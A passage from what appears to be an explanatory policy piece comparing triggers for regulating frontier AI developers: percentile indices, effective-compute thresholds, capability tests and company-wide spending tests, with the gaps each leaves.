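| Company spending | Accounts and spending plans | Before training | Misses cheap followers |

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself, like the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income. Each year, models would be ranked by an index that combines compute with tests for specific risks, and the top 5% to 10% would face extra scrutiny. This would follow the frontier without anyone having to forecast it. But a percentile depends on which models are in the sample. If 1,000 models came out in a year, the top 5% would be 50 models, but if hobbyists released another 9,000 small ones, it would be 500. Selecting a fixed number of models, or setting the threshold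 at a fraction of the largest training run's compute, would avoid this problem.

Several companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and software improves threefold, a developer would reach the fourfold threshold about every six months.

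A company can run experiments to estimate its own gains in effective compute, but a regulator would find this much harder. A method such as InstructGPT can bring a huge gain on one test and none on another, so whether it counted as a fourfold increase in effective compute would depend on the test. Checking a company's estimate could also expose its trade secrets. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend against using effective compute in regulation for now.

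Capability tests come closer than training compute to measuring what regulators care about. Their results depend on the software around the model and on how much inference compute the testers allow, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) treats a score as a possible underestimate. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't passed a threshold, though a high score is good evidence that it has. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. This is a good argument against using tests as the first filter, but it is weaker once a company is covered and the law requires the tests.

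Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their example, the law would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, or plans to. They compare this to regulating banks, where a product's safety depends on how the bank behaves every day, and contrast it with regulating drugs, which regulators can approve once. A company-wide rule would cover distilled models, groups of small models working together, and dangers that don't come from any one model, such as the theft of a secret training method. Unlike California's revenue test, it would also cover a well-funded start-up with little revenue.

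A spending test has a gap too, because it probably wouldn't cover MiniMax and Z.ai, although both train capable models. OpenAI's spending on research computing alone would meet the threshold. The gap matters more the faster other companies can reproduce frontier abilities at low cost. Lowering the threshold would cover MiniMax and Z.ai, but also many companies that pose little risk.

Governments can combine these triggers. They could use compute or spending to decide which developers have to report and run tests, then use the results to decide what else those developers must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider using a model's compute to trigger duties for the whole company. Neither combination would reliably find a small developer that had copied a frontier model's abilities. Regulators would have to test some released models themselves, whatever their training compute, to find such a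 developer.
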